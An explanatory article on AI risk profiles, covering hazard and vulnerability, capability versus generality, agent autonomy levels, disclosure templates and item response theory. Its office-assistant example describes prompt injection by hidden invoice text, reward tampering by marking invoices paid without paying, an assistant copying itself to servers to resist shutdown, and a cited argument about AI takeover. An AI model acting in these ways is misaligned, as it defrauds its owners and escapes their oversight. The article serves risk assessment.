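# Risk profiles of AI systems, and what capability and generality say about safety

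## What a risk profile of an AI system is

A risk profile of an AI system is a structured description of the properties that affect how much harm the system could cause or suffer. It covers what the system can do, how widely and how evenly it can do it, what it tends to do when it has several options, how easily an attacker can subvert it, and where people have deployed it. Developers can use it to decide whether to release a system and with what restrictions, and regulators and buyers can use it to check the developer's judgement. Much of the vocabulary comes from the older safety engineering of chemical plants, aircraft and reactors, and a few of the terms fit AI poorly.

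### Risk, hazard, exposure and vulnerability

In safety work, risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. The European Union's AI Act uses that definition, as *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) explains, and it counts only harms, in particular harms to health, safety and fundamental rights. The international standard ISO 31073 lets good outcomes count as well, which suits a company considering a venture better than a person concerned about being harmed. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies to AI an older definition, which Kaplan and Garrick proposed in 1981. They added a scenario to likelihood and severity, which is necessary because nobody can estimate the probability of an unspecified harm. A risk then has three parts: what could happen, how likely it is, and what would follow.

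A risk profile should state likelihood and severity separately, not just their product. A one-in-ten chance of losing £500 and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing £50,000 both give an expected loss of £50, but a small firm can absorb the first loss, while the second might close it. The firm most needs to know which of these risks it faces, and the expected loss alone doesn't show that.

Writers on AI often use "hazard" and "risk" interchangeably, as *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) points out, although the fields these terms come from distinguish between them. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, define a hazard as a source of danger with the potential to harm. Exposure is how much people, property or other systems come into contact with the hazard, and vulnerability is how susceptible they are to its damage.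 In their example of a car crash, slowing down reduces the hazard, choosing safer roads reduces exposure, and wearing a seatbelt reduces vulnerability. The IPCC (2021), the United Nations' panel on climate science, divides climate risk in the same way.

Hendrycks and Mazeika write the relation as an equation:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

The multiplication signs only indicate that the factors interact, and the equation isn't meant for calculating with actual numbers. It does show that reducing any one factor to zero removes the risk. A longer version divides the right-hand side by the ability to cope, meaning the ability to recover afterwards. If that ability falls to zero, as Hendrycks and Mazeika think it might once people lose control of a very strong AI system, the risk has no upper limit.

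One AI example is an office assistant built around a language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce text of its own. A firm has added software that lets the model open the inbox, send email and make payments from the company account. This makes the assistant an agent, an AI system that plans and carries out tasks in several steps, using tools, with little human oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda that more than a hundred scientists and officials discussed, lists the worries about such agents with access to private email: they can be unreliable, they can take harmful actions, and fraudsters can hijack them.

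Suppose a fraudster sends an invoice with a line of white text on a white background, telling the assistant to pay a different account. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The hazard is how many such emails arrive and how cleverly they are written. Exposure is the money and data the assistant can reach, and the number of outside messages it opens. Vulnerability is how readily the assistant follows instructions inside an email. The firm can reduce the hazard by filtering the mail, the exposure by capping payments at £200, and the vulnerability by buying a model trained to ignore instructions from strangers. It is also somewhat better able to cope with an attack if its bank can recall a payment the next morning.

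The word "vulnerability" has different meanings in two papers on AI risk assessment. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) uses it for attributes of the people whom an AI system affects, such as poverty or lack of education. *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C²AIRA)* (2023) uses it for an internal weakness of the AI system. Both uses are legitimate, but mixing them causes trouble because a firm can patch its system but can't patch 
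its customers' circumstances. The second sense is the useful one for a profile of the system, where a vulnerability is a weakness through which an attacker or an unusual input can make the system misbehave. The circumstances of the people affected still matter, but they belong in the description of where the system operates.

### Why a single score is not enough

Many comparisons of AI systems rest on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The headline result is usually an average.

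Two hypothetical office assistants each complete 90 of the 100 tasks in a benchmark, which range from copying an account number to reconciling a year of invoices in three currencies. Assistant A fails the 10 hardest tasks. Assistant B fails 10 tasks scattered over the whole range, including copying the account number. The owner of A can write a rule that sends tasks above a certain difficulty to a person, and if the benchmark resembles the firm's real work, few errors will remain. Such a rule doesn't help with B. Its owner can either check every task, which removes much of the benefit of having an assistant, or accept errors in about one task in ten without knowing which tasks are wrong.

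The average also doesn't show how a system failed. An assistant that hands a task back with a note that it could not finish scores zero, and so does one that pays the wrong supplier and reports success. Burden and Hernández-Orallo (2020) object in *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees* that many different patterns of behaviour can produce the same average, and they propose measuring generality, capability and control separately.

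High benchmark scores are also limited evidence of reliability, because a system in use performs far more tasks than a benchmark contains. Hendrycks and Mazeika count reliability in "nines". A success probability *p* has *k* = −log₁₀(1 − *p*) nines, so 90% is one nine and 99.99% is four. An assistant that makes 200 payments a day will get about 20 wrong every day at one nine, one every five days at three nines, and one every fifty days at four. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, assistants with three and four nines would both usually score 100.

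A reliable system can still be unsafe. An assistant might pay every invoice accurately and on time, for example, but fail to reject forged ones. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) makes this point against much of the technical literature. Dobbe, who works in the engineering tradition known as system safety, holds that safety belongs to the model, software, operators and organisation together, and that nobody can establish it by examining the model alone. This is a serious objection to a profile that consists only of test scores, but less so to one that also describes where the system runs and who can stop it.

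### Capability, generality, propensity and vulnerability

The office assistant helps to keep apart four properties that people often run together.

Capability is what the assistant can do, measured by the difficulty of the tasks it solves. Noticing that a supplier's new bank details do not match last year's contract takes more capability than writing a polite payment reminder. Permission is separate from capability, so a very capable assistant may have no access to the bank account while a much weaker one has full access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) treats permissions as part of the deployment environment, along with the resources a system can reach and the importance of the systems it touches. A customer-service chatbot and an agent with access to cloud servers could contain the same model and still need very different profiles.

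Generality has two meanings. The more familiar one is breadth, the range of domains in which a system performs well. An assistant that handles invoices, travel bookings and employment contracts has more breadth than one that handles only invoices. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) uses the word in this sense and treats generality as a matter of degree. The other meaning is consistency, or how evenly a system solves tasks up to the difficulty at which its success falls off. On the same 100 tasks, Assistant A was consistent and Assistant B was not. A system can easily have one kind of generality without the other. For example, a program that only translates could be perfectly consistent and have almost no breadth.

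Propensity is what a system tends to do, as distinct from what it can do. Two assistants may be equally able to email the client list to an outside contractor, but one sends it whenever that would finish a job sooner, while the other asks first. Both would score the same on a test of that ability. Developers shape propensities in part through reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. A poorly chosen reward can produce propensities the developers did not intend. If the reward counts only invoices cleared per hour, for example, training may well produce an assistant that clears invoices without reading them.

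A vulnerability may not show in normal use. An assistant may go a year without paying an unknown account, which makes its ordinary propensities look excellent, and then pay one when it receives an email with the right hidden sentence in it. Testers have to attack the assistant or give it strange inputs to find such a weakness.

Evaluators need all of these because none is enough to judge harm on its own. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, judging how likely a dangerous capability is to cause harm also requires evidence about the propensity to use it. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh et al., 2023) adds that capability tests can give early warning, but that whether a capability leads to harm depends on who uses the system, for what purpose and under which circumstances. For example, a system that can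 write convincing emails in a finance director's style is convenient for the director, but someone who has stolen the director's password could use it to commit fraud.

### Accidents, misuse and loss of control

An accident is a harm that nobody intended, such as when the assistant pays the same invoice twice or sends the payroll file to the wrong person. Misuse is a harm that someone intended. An employee might have the assistant forge supplier letters, or an outsider might hijack it with hidden text. In a loss of control, one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is impossible or extremely difficult. For example, the assistant might copy itself to rented servers and keep paying for them after the firm has tried to shut it down.

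Bengio and colleagues divide the field slightly differently. They group unreliability and loss of control together as malfunctions, and add a class of systemic risks, such as effects on the labour market. Systemic risks come from the spread of AI across society more than from any one system, so they fit badly into a single system's profile. There is still a good reason to separate loss of control from ordinary accidents. An accident such as a double payment needs only a mistake, while loss of control, on their account, needs three things at once: capabilities sufficient to undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment environment that gives the system the opportunity. Each of the three is an entry in a risk profile, and a low value on any one of them is enough to prevent loss of control.

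The three kinds of harm also need separate treatment because a property such as capability can make one kind less likely and another more likely. A more capable assistant makes fewer double payments, and Burden and Hernández-Orallo rightly count incompetence as a danger. But people at least know to look for the kinds of failures a weak system makes. As a system becomes more capable, its owner finds it harder to foresee how it will do a difficult task and what it will disturb along the way. Once it surpasses the owner in some domain, the owner can't fully predict what it will do there. A more capable assistant also produces better forged letters for the employee who wants them.

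Obedience is harder to assess because it can reduce one risk while increasing another. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) discusses this problem for artificial general intelligence, defined as hypothetical AI that surpasses humans at virtually every kind of intellectual work. If such a system were misaligned, meaning that its goals differed from those its designers intended, it would have reason to gather power and resources, which help with almost any goal, and it might eventually take control away from humanity. If it were aligned and did what its operators wanted, it would give them more power than any person has ever had, and some operators will have bad intentions. Preventing a takeover by making the system obedient therefore makes misuse possible, because operators can't carry out a plan with a system that ignores their instructions.

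Some critics of the takeover half of this argument object that a moderate amount of power serves most goals about as well as an extreme amount, and that seizing more has drawbacks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that the drawbacks would be small for a system far superior to humans, and that more power is always useful for open-ended goals, such as maximising pleasure without limit of time or place. They concede that this part of the discussion is speculative. They also describe the dilemma as a tradeoff that depends on context, and think some forms of alignment could in principle avoid making misuse easier. It matters a great deal whom the system is aligned with. An office assistant that does whatever the finance director says will not pursue goals of its own, but it will help the director embezzle. An assistant that refuses certain orders from anyone would prevent some of the embezzling,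 but it would also sometimes disobey its owner.

### Whether capability predicts safety, and what safety costs

*Paradigms of Artificial General Intelligence and Their Associated Risks*, a project at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, starts by contrasting a machine translation system, which does one task, with a versatile home assistant that takes on more and more tasks. The contrast raises the question of whether the extra generality brings extra risk, and more broadly whether capability and generality predict safe behaviour at all. If they do, a developer can estimate much of a system's risk from existing capability and generality scores; otherwise, the developer has to test for safety separately.

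A correlation coefficient measures this kind of relation on a scale from −1 to 1. If a group of models is ranked once by capability and once by safety, a coefficient of 1 means that the two rankings are the same, −1 means that one is the reverse of the other, and a value near 0 means that a model's place in one ranking is little help in predicting its place in the other. A high value would not prove that capability makes models safe, since the developers with the most money may be spending it on both.

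The other large question is how much performance a system loses when it is made safer. Suppose the firm tries three settings for its assistant. If it must ask a person before every payment, it clears 60 invoices a day and makes no wrong payments. If it asks only above £1,000, it clears 150 and makes one wrong payment. If it uses a clumsy fraud filter instead of any human check, it clears 120 and makes three. The filter is a poor choice whichever measure the firm cares about more, because the £1,000 rule clears more invoices with fewer wrong payments. The other two settings form the Pareto frontier, the set of options that cannot be improved on one measure without getting worse on the other. Switching from the £1,000 rule to asking every time avoids one wrong payment but clears 90 fewer invoices a day. A better filter might remove this trade-off.

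## Which characteristics of a system go into the profile

A risk profile needs to list characteristics that someone can check. The owner of an AI office assistant can find out whether it keeps a memory between jobs, which accounts it can access, and whether a person can stop it partway through a payment, but nobody can directly observe how dangerous it is. Researchers have proposed several lists of such characteristics and disagree about what belongs on them.

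### Design features that create a hazard

*Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics* (Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2019) collects design features that earlier safety research had tied to some danger, partly because developers who know that a feature is hazardous can sometimes leave it out. The paper excludes malicious or careless use of a system that works correctly, so its list covers accidents and loss of control but not fraud. It sorts the features into those inside the system, those that concern the environment's effect on the system, and those that concern the system's effect on the environment.

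The internal features mostly create the same hazard: the system drifts away from what its designers intended and nobody notices. Interpretability is the extent to which people can identify a system's goals and explain its behaviour, and without it they have little chance of spotting the drift. Persistence means running for long periods without a reset. It gives a system time to meet conditions its designers didn't foresee, suffer a failed component, or carry out a long plan that the operator has overlooked. Wiping the office assistant's memory every night would help less than it seems because, as Hernández-Orallo and colleagues note, the environment also stores information. The assistant could pick up a mistake from an email it sent the day before.

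A system may also have a model of itself, which lets it predict what would happen if its own goals or behaviour changed and make plans that include such changes. The self-model may be wrong, which is a separate hazard. If the system tends to modify itself in pursuit of some overall goal, it works against an operator who wants to prevent the modifications.

The environment's influence on the system is also a hazard, because the system can learn the wrong lesson or tamper with the signal it learns from. Suppose the firm rewards its assistant for each invoice marked "paid", and the assistant can write to the ledger that holds the marks. The assistant can then earn the same reward by marking an invoice without paying it. Even without tampering, if some behaviour happens to give a system more computing power and its performance improves as a result, training will reinforce the acquisition of computing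 power. The survey also covers access to input and output channels, because a system that can alter its own inputs can deceive itself. The main safeguard against these hazards is the operator's ability to halt the system, modify it or change its goals while it runs. A profile should record whether the system cooperates when the change conflicts with its current goal.

Systems can also cause physical harm directly, for example through a robotic hand or access to a car's steering. A system also becomes a hazard when people rely on it to prevent harm, as they might with AI in an electricity grid, because its failure alone can then hurt someone. If the firm stops looking for forged invoices because the assistant now does that, it needs a fallback in case the assistant's check fails.

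A longer and more speculative list in the same survey includes some characteristics that a firm could easily overlook. A system that depends on live outside data, such as a GPS signal, may fail when the data stop. A system that models other people's beliefs can better anticipate what they will do, but may also become better at deceiving them. A change made just before deployment can invalidate all earlier testing. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also distinguish systems with a fixed repertoire of tasks from systems without one, which is an early version of breadth.

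Most of these entries are questions or categories with no common scale, so they don't help much in comparing two systems. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also acknowledge that they do not fully consider performance, autonomy and generality.

### Levels for AI agents

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade AI agents on autonomy, generality, goal complexity and efficacy (an agent's ability to perceive and change its surroundings). Each scale runs from 0 to 5, and they adapted the autonomy scale from the one engineers use for self-driving cars. In the table, "principal" means the person or group the agent works for.

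| Level | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | Only observes | No goal | No task in any domain |
| 1 | Automates one task under a principal who directly oversees the rest | Constrained impact in a simulation | One goal, by a direct route | One task, such as a single game |
| 2 | Automates several tasks while the principal stays ready to take over | Intermediate impact in a simulation, or constrained impact through people | One goal, by a longer sequence of actions | Closely related tasks, such as board games |
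| 3 | Does most tasks alone but needs input on critical decisions | Comprehensive impact in a simulation, intermediate through people, or constrained in the physical world | Several subgoals, by fairly direct routes | Several domains that need different abilities |
| 4 | Does all tasks alone in certain circumstances | Comprehensive impact through people, or intermediate in the physical world | Many subgoals that need balancing and sequencing | Most domains of human thought |
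| 5 | Does all tasks without oversight | Comprehensive impact in the physical world | Generates its own goals without limit | All domains of human thought |

Efficacy combines two judgements: how large the agent's impact is (constrained, intermediate or comprehensive), and whether it acts in a simulation, through people, or directly on the physical world. If each is numbered from 1 to 3 in that order, a simple sum reproduces the grid that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give:

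Efficacy = impact + environment − 1

The exception is an agent that only observes, which gets 0. Because the two numbers are added, a program with complete control of a simulated world gets 3 + 1 − 1 = 3, the same score as a robot with a small effect on the real world (1 + 3 − 1 = 3). But if nothing can leave the simulation, the program can't hurt anybody outside it, while the robot can break someone's foot. Multiplying the two numbers, and counting a sealed simulation as zero, would avoid the tie. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer the levels only as rough heuristics, and say that the weights may need adjusting and that adding speed, scale and reversibility might improve the grid.

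They profile four older systems. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, gets 3 for autonomy because it chooses its moves without help, although people start and end the games. It gets 1 for efficacy because it affects only a simulated game, 2 for goal complexity because winning is a single goal that takes a long sequence of moves, and 1 for generality. ChatGPT-3.5, a chatbot from 2022, gets 2 for autonomy because a person has to start each task and check the answer, 2 for efficacy because it affects the world only through its readers, and 3 for both goal complexity and generality. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a later chatbot with access to tools such as a web browser, also gets 3 for generality but scores one level higher than ChatGPT-3.5 on the other three characteristics. A Waymo self-driving car gets 4 for autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity, but only 2 for generality because all its tasks are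 part of driving.

How well a system does its job has little effect on these profiles. AlphaGo played Go at a superhuman level, yet it is rated lowest of the four systems on every dimension except autonomy. Low ratings seem reasonable for a system that plays a board game, but they would be less reasonable for one that was equally good at breaking into computers.

Since new tools, memory or surroundings can change an agent's levels, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel recommend reassessing each deployment regularly. They also match oversight to the levels. Periodic review may be enough for an agent that automates a single task, while one at autonomy level 4 may need continuous monitoring and a way to override it. They don't consider level 5 a desirable goal unless the agent is robustly aligned and has strict limits on its reach and capabilities.

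### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

The research priorities for AI safety set out in Singapore in 2026 use a shorter list: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at tasks). AlphaFold, a program that predicts how proteins fold, is highly intelligent in one narrow domain but has no autonomy or generality. A robotic lawn mower has a lot of autonomy but little generality or intelligence. Both are easy to control. On this view, even a future self-driving car that outperformed every human driver would pose a negligible risk of loss of control, because it could only drive. Systems with all three traits are the hardest to align or control.

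A plausible reason is that each trait makes up for a limit on the others. A very good driving program can't rent a server or talk a technician into leaving a door open. A broad and intelligent system that only answers questions needs a person to carry out its plans, who may notice that something is wrong. Under this scheme, removing any one trait should reduce the risk. A developer can confine an agent's actions, remove a model's knowledge of dangerous subjects, or use a weaker model for easy work, though this usually reduces performance somewhat.

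A narrow system isn't necessarily safe. Computer worms have spread far beyond their creators' control with almost no intelligence or breadth, because they could copy themselves. This suggests that the ability to replicate deserves its own entry in the profile, though the three traits may still be worst in combination.

In the Singapore scheme, a self-driving car is an example of a system that people can easily control, while in the four-dimension profiles no system has a higher level of autonomy or efficacy. Both can be right, because the Singapore claim is about loss of control and efficacy is about any effect on the world. A car that poses no risk of escaping human control can still hit a cyclist, and a regulator who looked only for the combination of three traits would have little reason to check whether it brakes safely.

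### The office assistant under both schemes

Suppose the office assistant reads the inbox, answers suppliers, books travel, and pays invoices of up to £1,000 without asking. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scales, its autonomy could be 4, because it works alone until a payment exceeds £1,000, when a person takes over. Level 3 fits about as well, because large payments are the critical decisions on which it needs input. Its goal complexity is 3 or 4, depending on how many things it must handle at once to process the invoices, and its generality is probably 3.

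Efficacy is harder to rate. A bank transfer involves no human intermediary and no tangible object, so the assistant is acting neither through people nor in the physical world as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define it. They faced a similar problem with Claude, which they describe as working mainly through people but with more direct influence through software, and gave it a 3. A rater who thinks the office assistant has an intermediate impact could give it 3 or 4, depending on which environment they choose. Another, who considers £1,000 a small sum, could give it 2. The same product might therefore score the same as ChatGPT-3.5 or a self-driving car.

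The Singapore scheme has no levels, so one can use it to say little more than that the assistant has considerable autonomy, fair breadth and modest intelligence.

The schemes differ more when the firm changes the assistant. If the firm removes its access to the bank account, efficacy falls on the four-dimension scales, but autonomy may stay the same because the assistant still does its remaining work unsupervised. The Singapore group counts the same restriction as a limit on autonomy. If the firm instead switches to a far more capable model but keeps the job and permissions the same, intelligence rises and the assistant moves towards the dangerous combination. The four-dimension ratings may not change, because none of the scales directly measures how well the agent performs. This is a serious gap because a more capable model is also harder to predict.

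Neither scheme covers how easily an instruction hidden in an invoice can redirect the assistant, or whether the assistant tends to ask before sending the client list. The firm would need separate tests for both.

### Disclosure templates

Buyers often can't test a system and have to depend on documents. Sherman and Eisenberg (2024), in *AI Risk Profiles*, propose a standard template for these documents. They wrote the paper at Credo AI, which sells AI governance software and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

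The central part is a table of nine categories of risk:

- abuse and misuse
- compliance
- environmental and societal impact
- explainability and transparency
- fairness and bias
- long-term and existential risk
- performance and robustness
- privacy
- security

For each category, the person writing the profile records whether the risk applies and whether the developer has done anything to reduce it. Other parts of the template cover the system's intended uses, the developer's reputation, test results, and compliance with laws and standards. The template is broader than the agent schemes, and the hidden instruction in the invoice could be recorded under security or robustness.

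A tick in the mitigation column means only that the developer has done something beyond training a model purely for performance. Sherman and Eisenberg stress that reducing a risk is not the same as eliminating it. The office assistant would get the same tick for a filter that catches one hidden instruction in ten as for one that catches nearly all of them. Sherman and Eisenberg considered numerical scores, which could distinguish the two filters, but chose ticks as more conservative because, without data on actual harms, a score depends on the profiler's subjective weighting. They admit that ticks can mislead too, since counting them gives a remote risk the same weight as an immediate one.

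They filled in the template for five products, including Claude, GitHub Copilot and the image generator Midjourney, using public information and no help from the vendors. The template doesn't seem to have become a standard. Saeri, Graham and colleagues reported in *Unmitigated?* (October 2026) that no framework standardises what companies in general disclose about AI risk.

Some developers publish documents in their own formats. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) lists Anthropic's system cards, which cover topics such as prompt injection; Meta's library of 22 cards; and Microsoft's transparency notes for its Copilot products. Such a document can help the firm with the office assistant. If it puts unsupervised payments out of scope, for instance, the firm knows it needs its own check on payments.

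Outside the large developers, the usual document is the model card, a short description that accompanies a published model. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) collected 461,181 of them from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, in July 2024. Only 64,116, or 14%, had a section related to risk, and 52,983 of those sections still held the default text asking the developer to fill in the risks. Removing duplicates left 2,672 cards with their own risk section, about 0.6% of the total. These counts show that a template alone doesn't produce disclosure, but they may not reflect the best-known systems, because many of the models without their own risk section are probably minor variants that few people use.

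Large companies do better, but many still acknowledge no AI risks. Saeri and colleagues searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies for any acknowledgement of 24 AI risks, which requires much less than a full profile. Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged none, as did an estimated 62% of the largest 1,000. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination and only 15% acknowledged misalignment. The sample excludes several leading developers because they were not listed on a stock exchange. A company may also manage a risk without mentioning it publicly, but a buyer has no way of knowing that.

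### Who assigns the levels, and whether they predict harm

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel assigned the levels for their four systems themselves, and they report no test of whether other raters would agree. Sherman and Eisenberg also wrote their own examples. They think the profiler's relationship with the developer may influence the result most, because an outsider can include embarrassing facts that the developer would omit, while the developer knows more about the system. They advise having several people with different views of risk contribute, which is sensible but doesn't measure agreement either. Judging by the office assistant example, careful raters could easily differ by a level or two. Giving the same twenty systems to several independent raters would be an easy way to find out.

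Measurement could replace some of the judgement. For efficacy, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest empowerment, an information-theoretic measure of how much an agent's actions can influence what it later observes. On a scale from 0 to 1, they would call an impact constrained below 0.33, intermediate from 0.33 to 0.67, and comprehensive above that. They don't calculate it for any of the four systems, and they say that choosing and validating the measures is still a significant undertaking. Empowerment also doesn't measure harm, since a program with complete control over a video game could score very high.

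Later research does not always use the levels along with the dimensions. In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) use the four dimensions to define an agent, without grading anything. They examined 1,304 papers on agent benchmarks and found none that met all their criteria for use in public bodies, which include realistic tasks and figures for cost and fairness. An official filling in a profile from published results would have to extrapolate from tests that measured something else.

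There is little evidence on whether any level predicts harm. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call efficacy a loose proxy for an agent's causal power, and they don't show that agents at level 4 cause more damage than agents at level 3. Empirical research on governing agents is also scarce. In *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, Raji and Bashir (2026) reviewed 21 peer-reviewed papers on the subject and labelled only one empirical. They also quote a Singapore government framework on the lack of consensus about what defines an agent, which makes it harder to validate a scale for agents.

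Rao and colleagues came closest to checking categories of risk against real events. They compared the risks listed in model cards and in a large collection of academic frameworks with 869 incidents from a public database of AI failures. The technical problems that developers tend to report, such as bias and model limitations, accounted for over half of the recorded harms, while the topics that researchers emphasise, such as governance and effects on society, accounted for under 15%. Both groups gave too little attention to malicious use and misinformation, which made up the largest share of incidents. These findings give some support for asking developers, and they are a reason to keep misuse in the template. But the database draws on media reports, so it will miss harms that are slow or hard to see, and Saeri and colleagues argue that AI is changing too quickly for past incidents to be a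 sufficient guide to future ones.

If a profile can go out of date that quickly, it should include an expiry condition. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes a profile that expires when the agent or its use changes materially. The proposed profile also sets minimum scores that an agent must reach regardless of its average, and grades the evidence by rigor and independence. Under the expiry rule, the firm would need a new profile for its office assistant after replacing the model, even if every level on the old one still looked correct.

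## Measuring capability and generality from success at each level of difficulty

If evaluators know how hard each task in a test is, they can measure a system's capability and generality from its results instead of assigning levels by judgement. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare candidates who answered different questions.

### Item response theory

Item response theory is a family of statistical models that estimate, from a table of right and wrong answers, how able each test-taker is and how hard each question, or item, is. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied it to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks, treating the models as test-takers and safe responses as right answers. They used the two-parameter version, in which the probability of a right answer is

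P = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the item's difficulty, on the same scale. The item's discrimination, a, sets how sharply the probability of success changes as ability passes b. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability.

When a model's ability equals an item's difficulty, its chance of success is 50% whatever the item's discrimination. A model with an ability of 3 has a 73% chance on an item of difficulty 2 if the discrimination is 1, and a 95% chance if it is 3. On an item of difficulty 4, the chances are 27% and 5%. An item with high discrimination therefore separates models with ability just above its difficulty from those with ability just below it. In the eight safety benchmarks, discrimination varied about tenfold between items of the same benchmark, so a plain count of right answers gives equal weight to items that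 provide very different amounts of information.

A "person-fit" statistic uses the fitted model to measure how unlikely a pattern of answers is at any one level of ability. An AI system that passes hard items and fails easy ones may have an ordinary total but an unlikely pattern. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried the statistic on models they had told to be extra cautious during a test. At a threshold that also flagged 10% of ordinary models, it flagged 90% of the runs when the instruction covered only one category of harmful request, and 97% when it applied only after a trigger phrase. It flagged only 35% when the models were cautious on every item, because uniform caution looks much like higher ability.

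The formula uses two numbers to describe each item but only one, ability, to describe each test-taker. Ability determines the difficulty at which a model succeeds half the time. It doesn't show whether the model is unusually erratic on items well below that difficulty, which is what the owner of an office assistant would most like to know.

### Capability as an area, generality as steepness

Evaluators can get a second number for the test-taker by plotting one system's success rate against the difficulty of the tasks. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) calls the result an agent characteristic curve, which should start high on easy tasks and fall as they get harder. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) fits the two-parameter formula to this curve, so the steepness a describes the agent.

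Burden and Hernández-Orallo define capability as the area under the characteristic curve, which plots success rate against difficulty, and generality as the curve's steepness, or some proxy for it. Suppose two hypothetical agents attempt tasks at five levels of difficulty, each one unit wide. Agent A succeeds at rates of 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, and agent B at 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. Both have a capability of 3.0, the sum of their rates. A is more general because its success rate drops from 1 to 0 between levels 3 and 4, while B's drops by only 0.1 per level. A is therefore reliable on tasks up to level 3. B fails one in five of even the easiest tasks, so restricting it to easier tasks would not make it safe to leave unsupervised.

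If the test's makers add five levels so hard that neither agent solves anything on them, both averages halve to 0.3, although neither agent has changed. Both areas stay at 3.0. A tester could add any number of impossible tasks and so push an average arbitrarily close to zero. Burden and Hernández-Orallo plot a real example, a simple learning program with an average of 0.28 and a capability of 3.32.

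Other changes to the test do affect the area. Adding an easy level that both agents always pass raises both areas by one unit. Agent B still solves 40% of the tasks at level 5, so its area is 3.0 only if it fails everything harder. If it would solve 30% at level 6, the five-level test underestimates its area. The test therefore has to include tasks hard enough that success falls to zero. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), which profiles models on 18 scales of task demands, also defines ability as an area.

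A faster drop in success indicates greater generality only between agents with similar areas under their success curves. With the area fixed, a sharper drop has to begin at a higher difficulty, so the agent succeeds over more of the easy range.

### Generality without a slope

Many real curves are too jagged to have a meaningful slope. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, replaced steepness with a quantity they call spread, which needs no fitted curve. If ψ(h) is the success rate at difficulty h, then

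Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

M = ∫ h · ψ(h) dh

S = √(2M − Ψ²)

Generality = 1/S

Ψ is the capability, M is the sum of successes weighted by difficulty, and S is the spread. Agent A has an M of 4.5, so its spread is √(9 − 9) = 0 and its generality is infinite. Agent B has an M of 6.5, so its spread is √(13 − 9) = 2 and its generality is 0.5.

When the curve never rises, the formula can be read more intuitively. We can picture an agent working its way up through the levels until it breaks down, with the curve recording the share of attempts still going at each difficulty. Capability is then the average breaking point, and spread is the standard deviation of the breaking points. Agent A always breaks down at the top of level 3. Agent B also averages 3, but its breaking points vary widely, since it breaks down immediately in 20% of attempts and gets through all five levels in 40%.

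As further examples, agent C succeeds 60% of the time at every level of difficulty, and agent D fails every task at levels 1 and 2 and solves every task at higher levels.

| Agent | Success at levels 1 to 5 | Average | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.6 | 3.0 | 0 | Infinite |
| B | 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.6 | 3.0 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.0 | 2.45 | 0.41 |
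| D | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.6 | 3.0 | 3.46 | 0.29 |

Agent D's curve is very steep but rises, so a measure of steepness that ignores direction might rate D as highly as A, while spread ranks D last. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also rescale generality to run from −1 to 1 so that they can compare tests with different scales of difficulty. Agents like D are at the bottom of this range, agents like C are at 0, and agents like A are at the top.

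They applied the measures to people, other animals and machines in 13 comparisons. In 12 of these, the correlation between capability and rescaled generality lay between −0.32 and 0.32. It was 0.03 among 496 people solving mazes, for example, and about 13% of those people did worse on the easier mazes than on the harder ones. In a test of continuing letter series, two simple programs that looked for arithmetic patterns scored high on capability but were less consistent than most of the humans, because they solved some difficult series and missed easy ones of a different kind. The exception was a study of object recognition, with a correlation of 0.92, and Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suspect that its narrow range of difficulties produced the high figure. So capability is usually a poor guide to consistency, and a profile needs both numbers. (Neither number is the "general factor" that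 statisticians extract from benchmark scores, which describes a whole population of models.)

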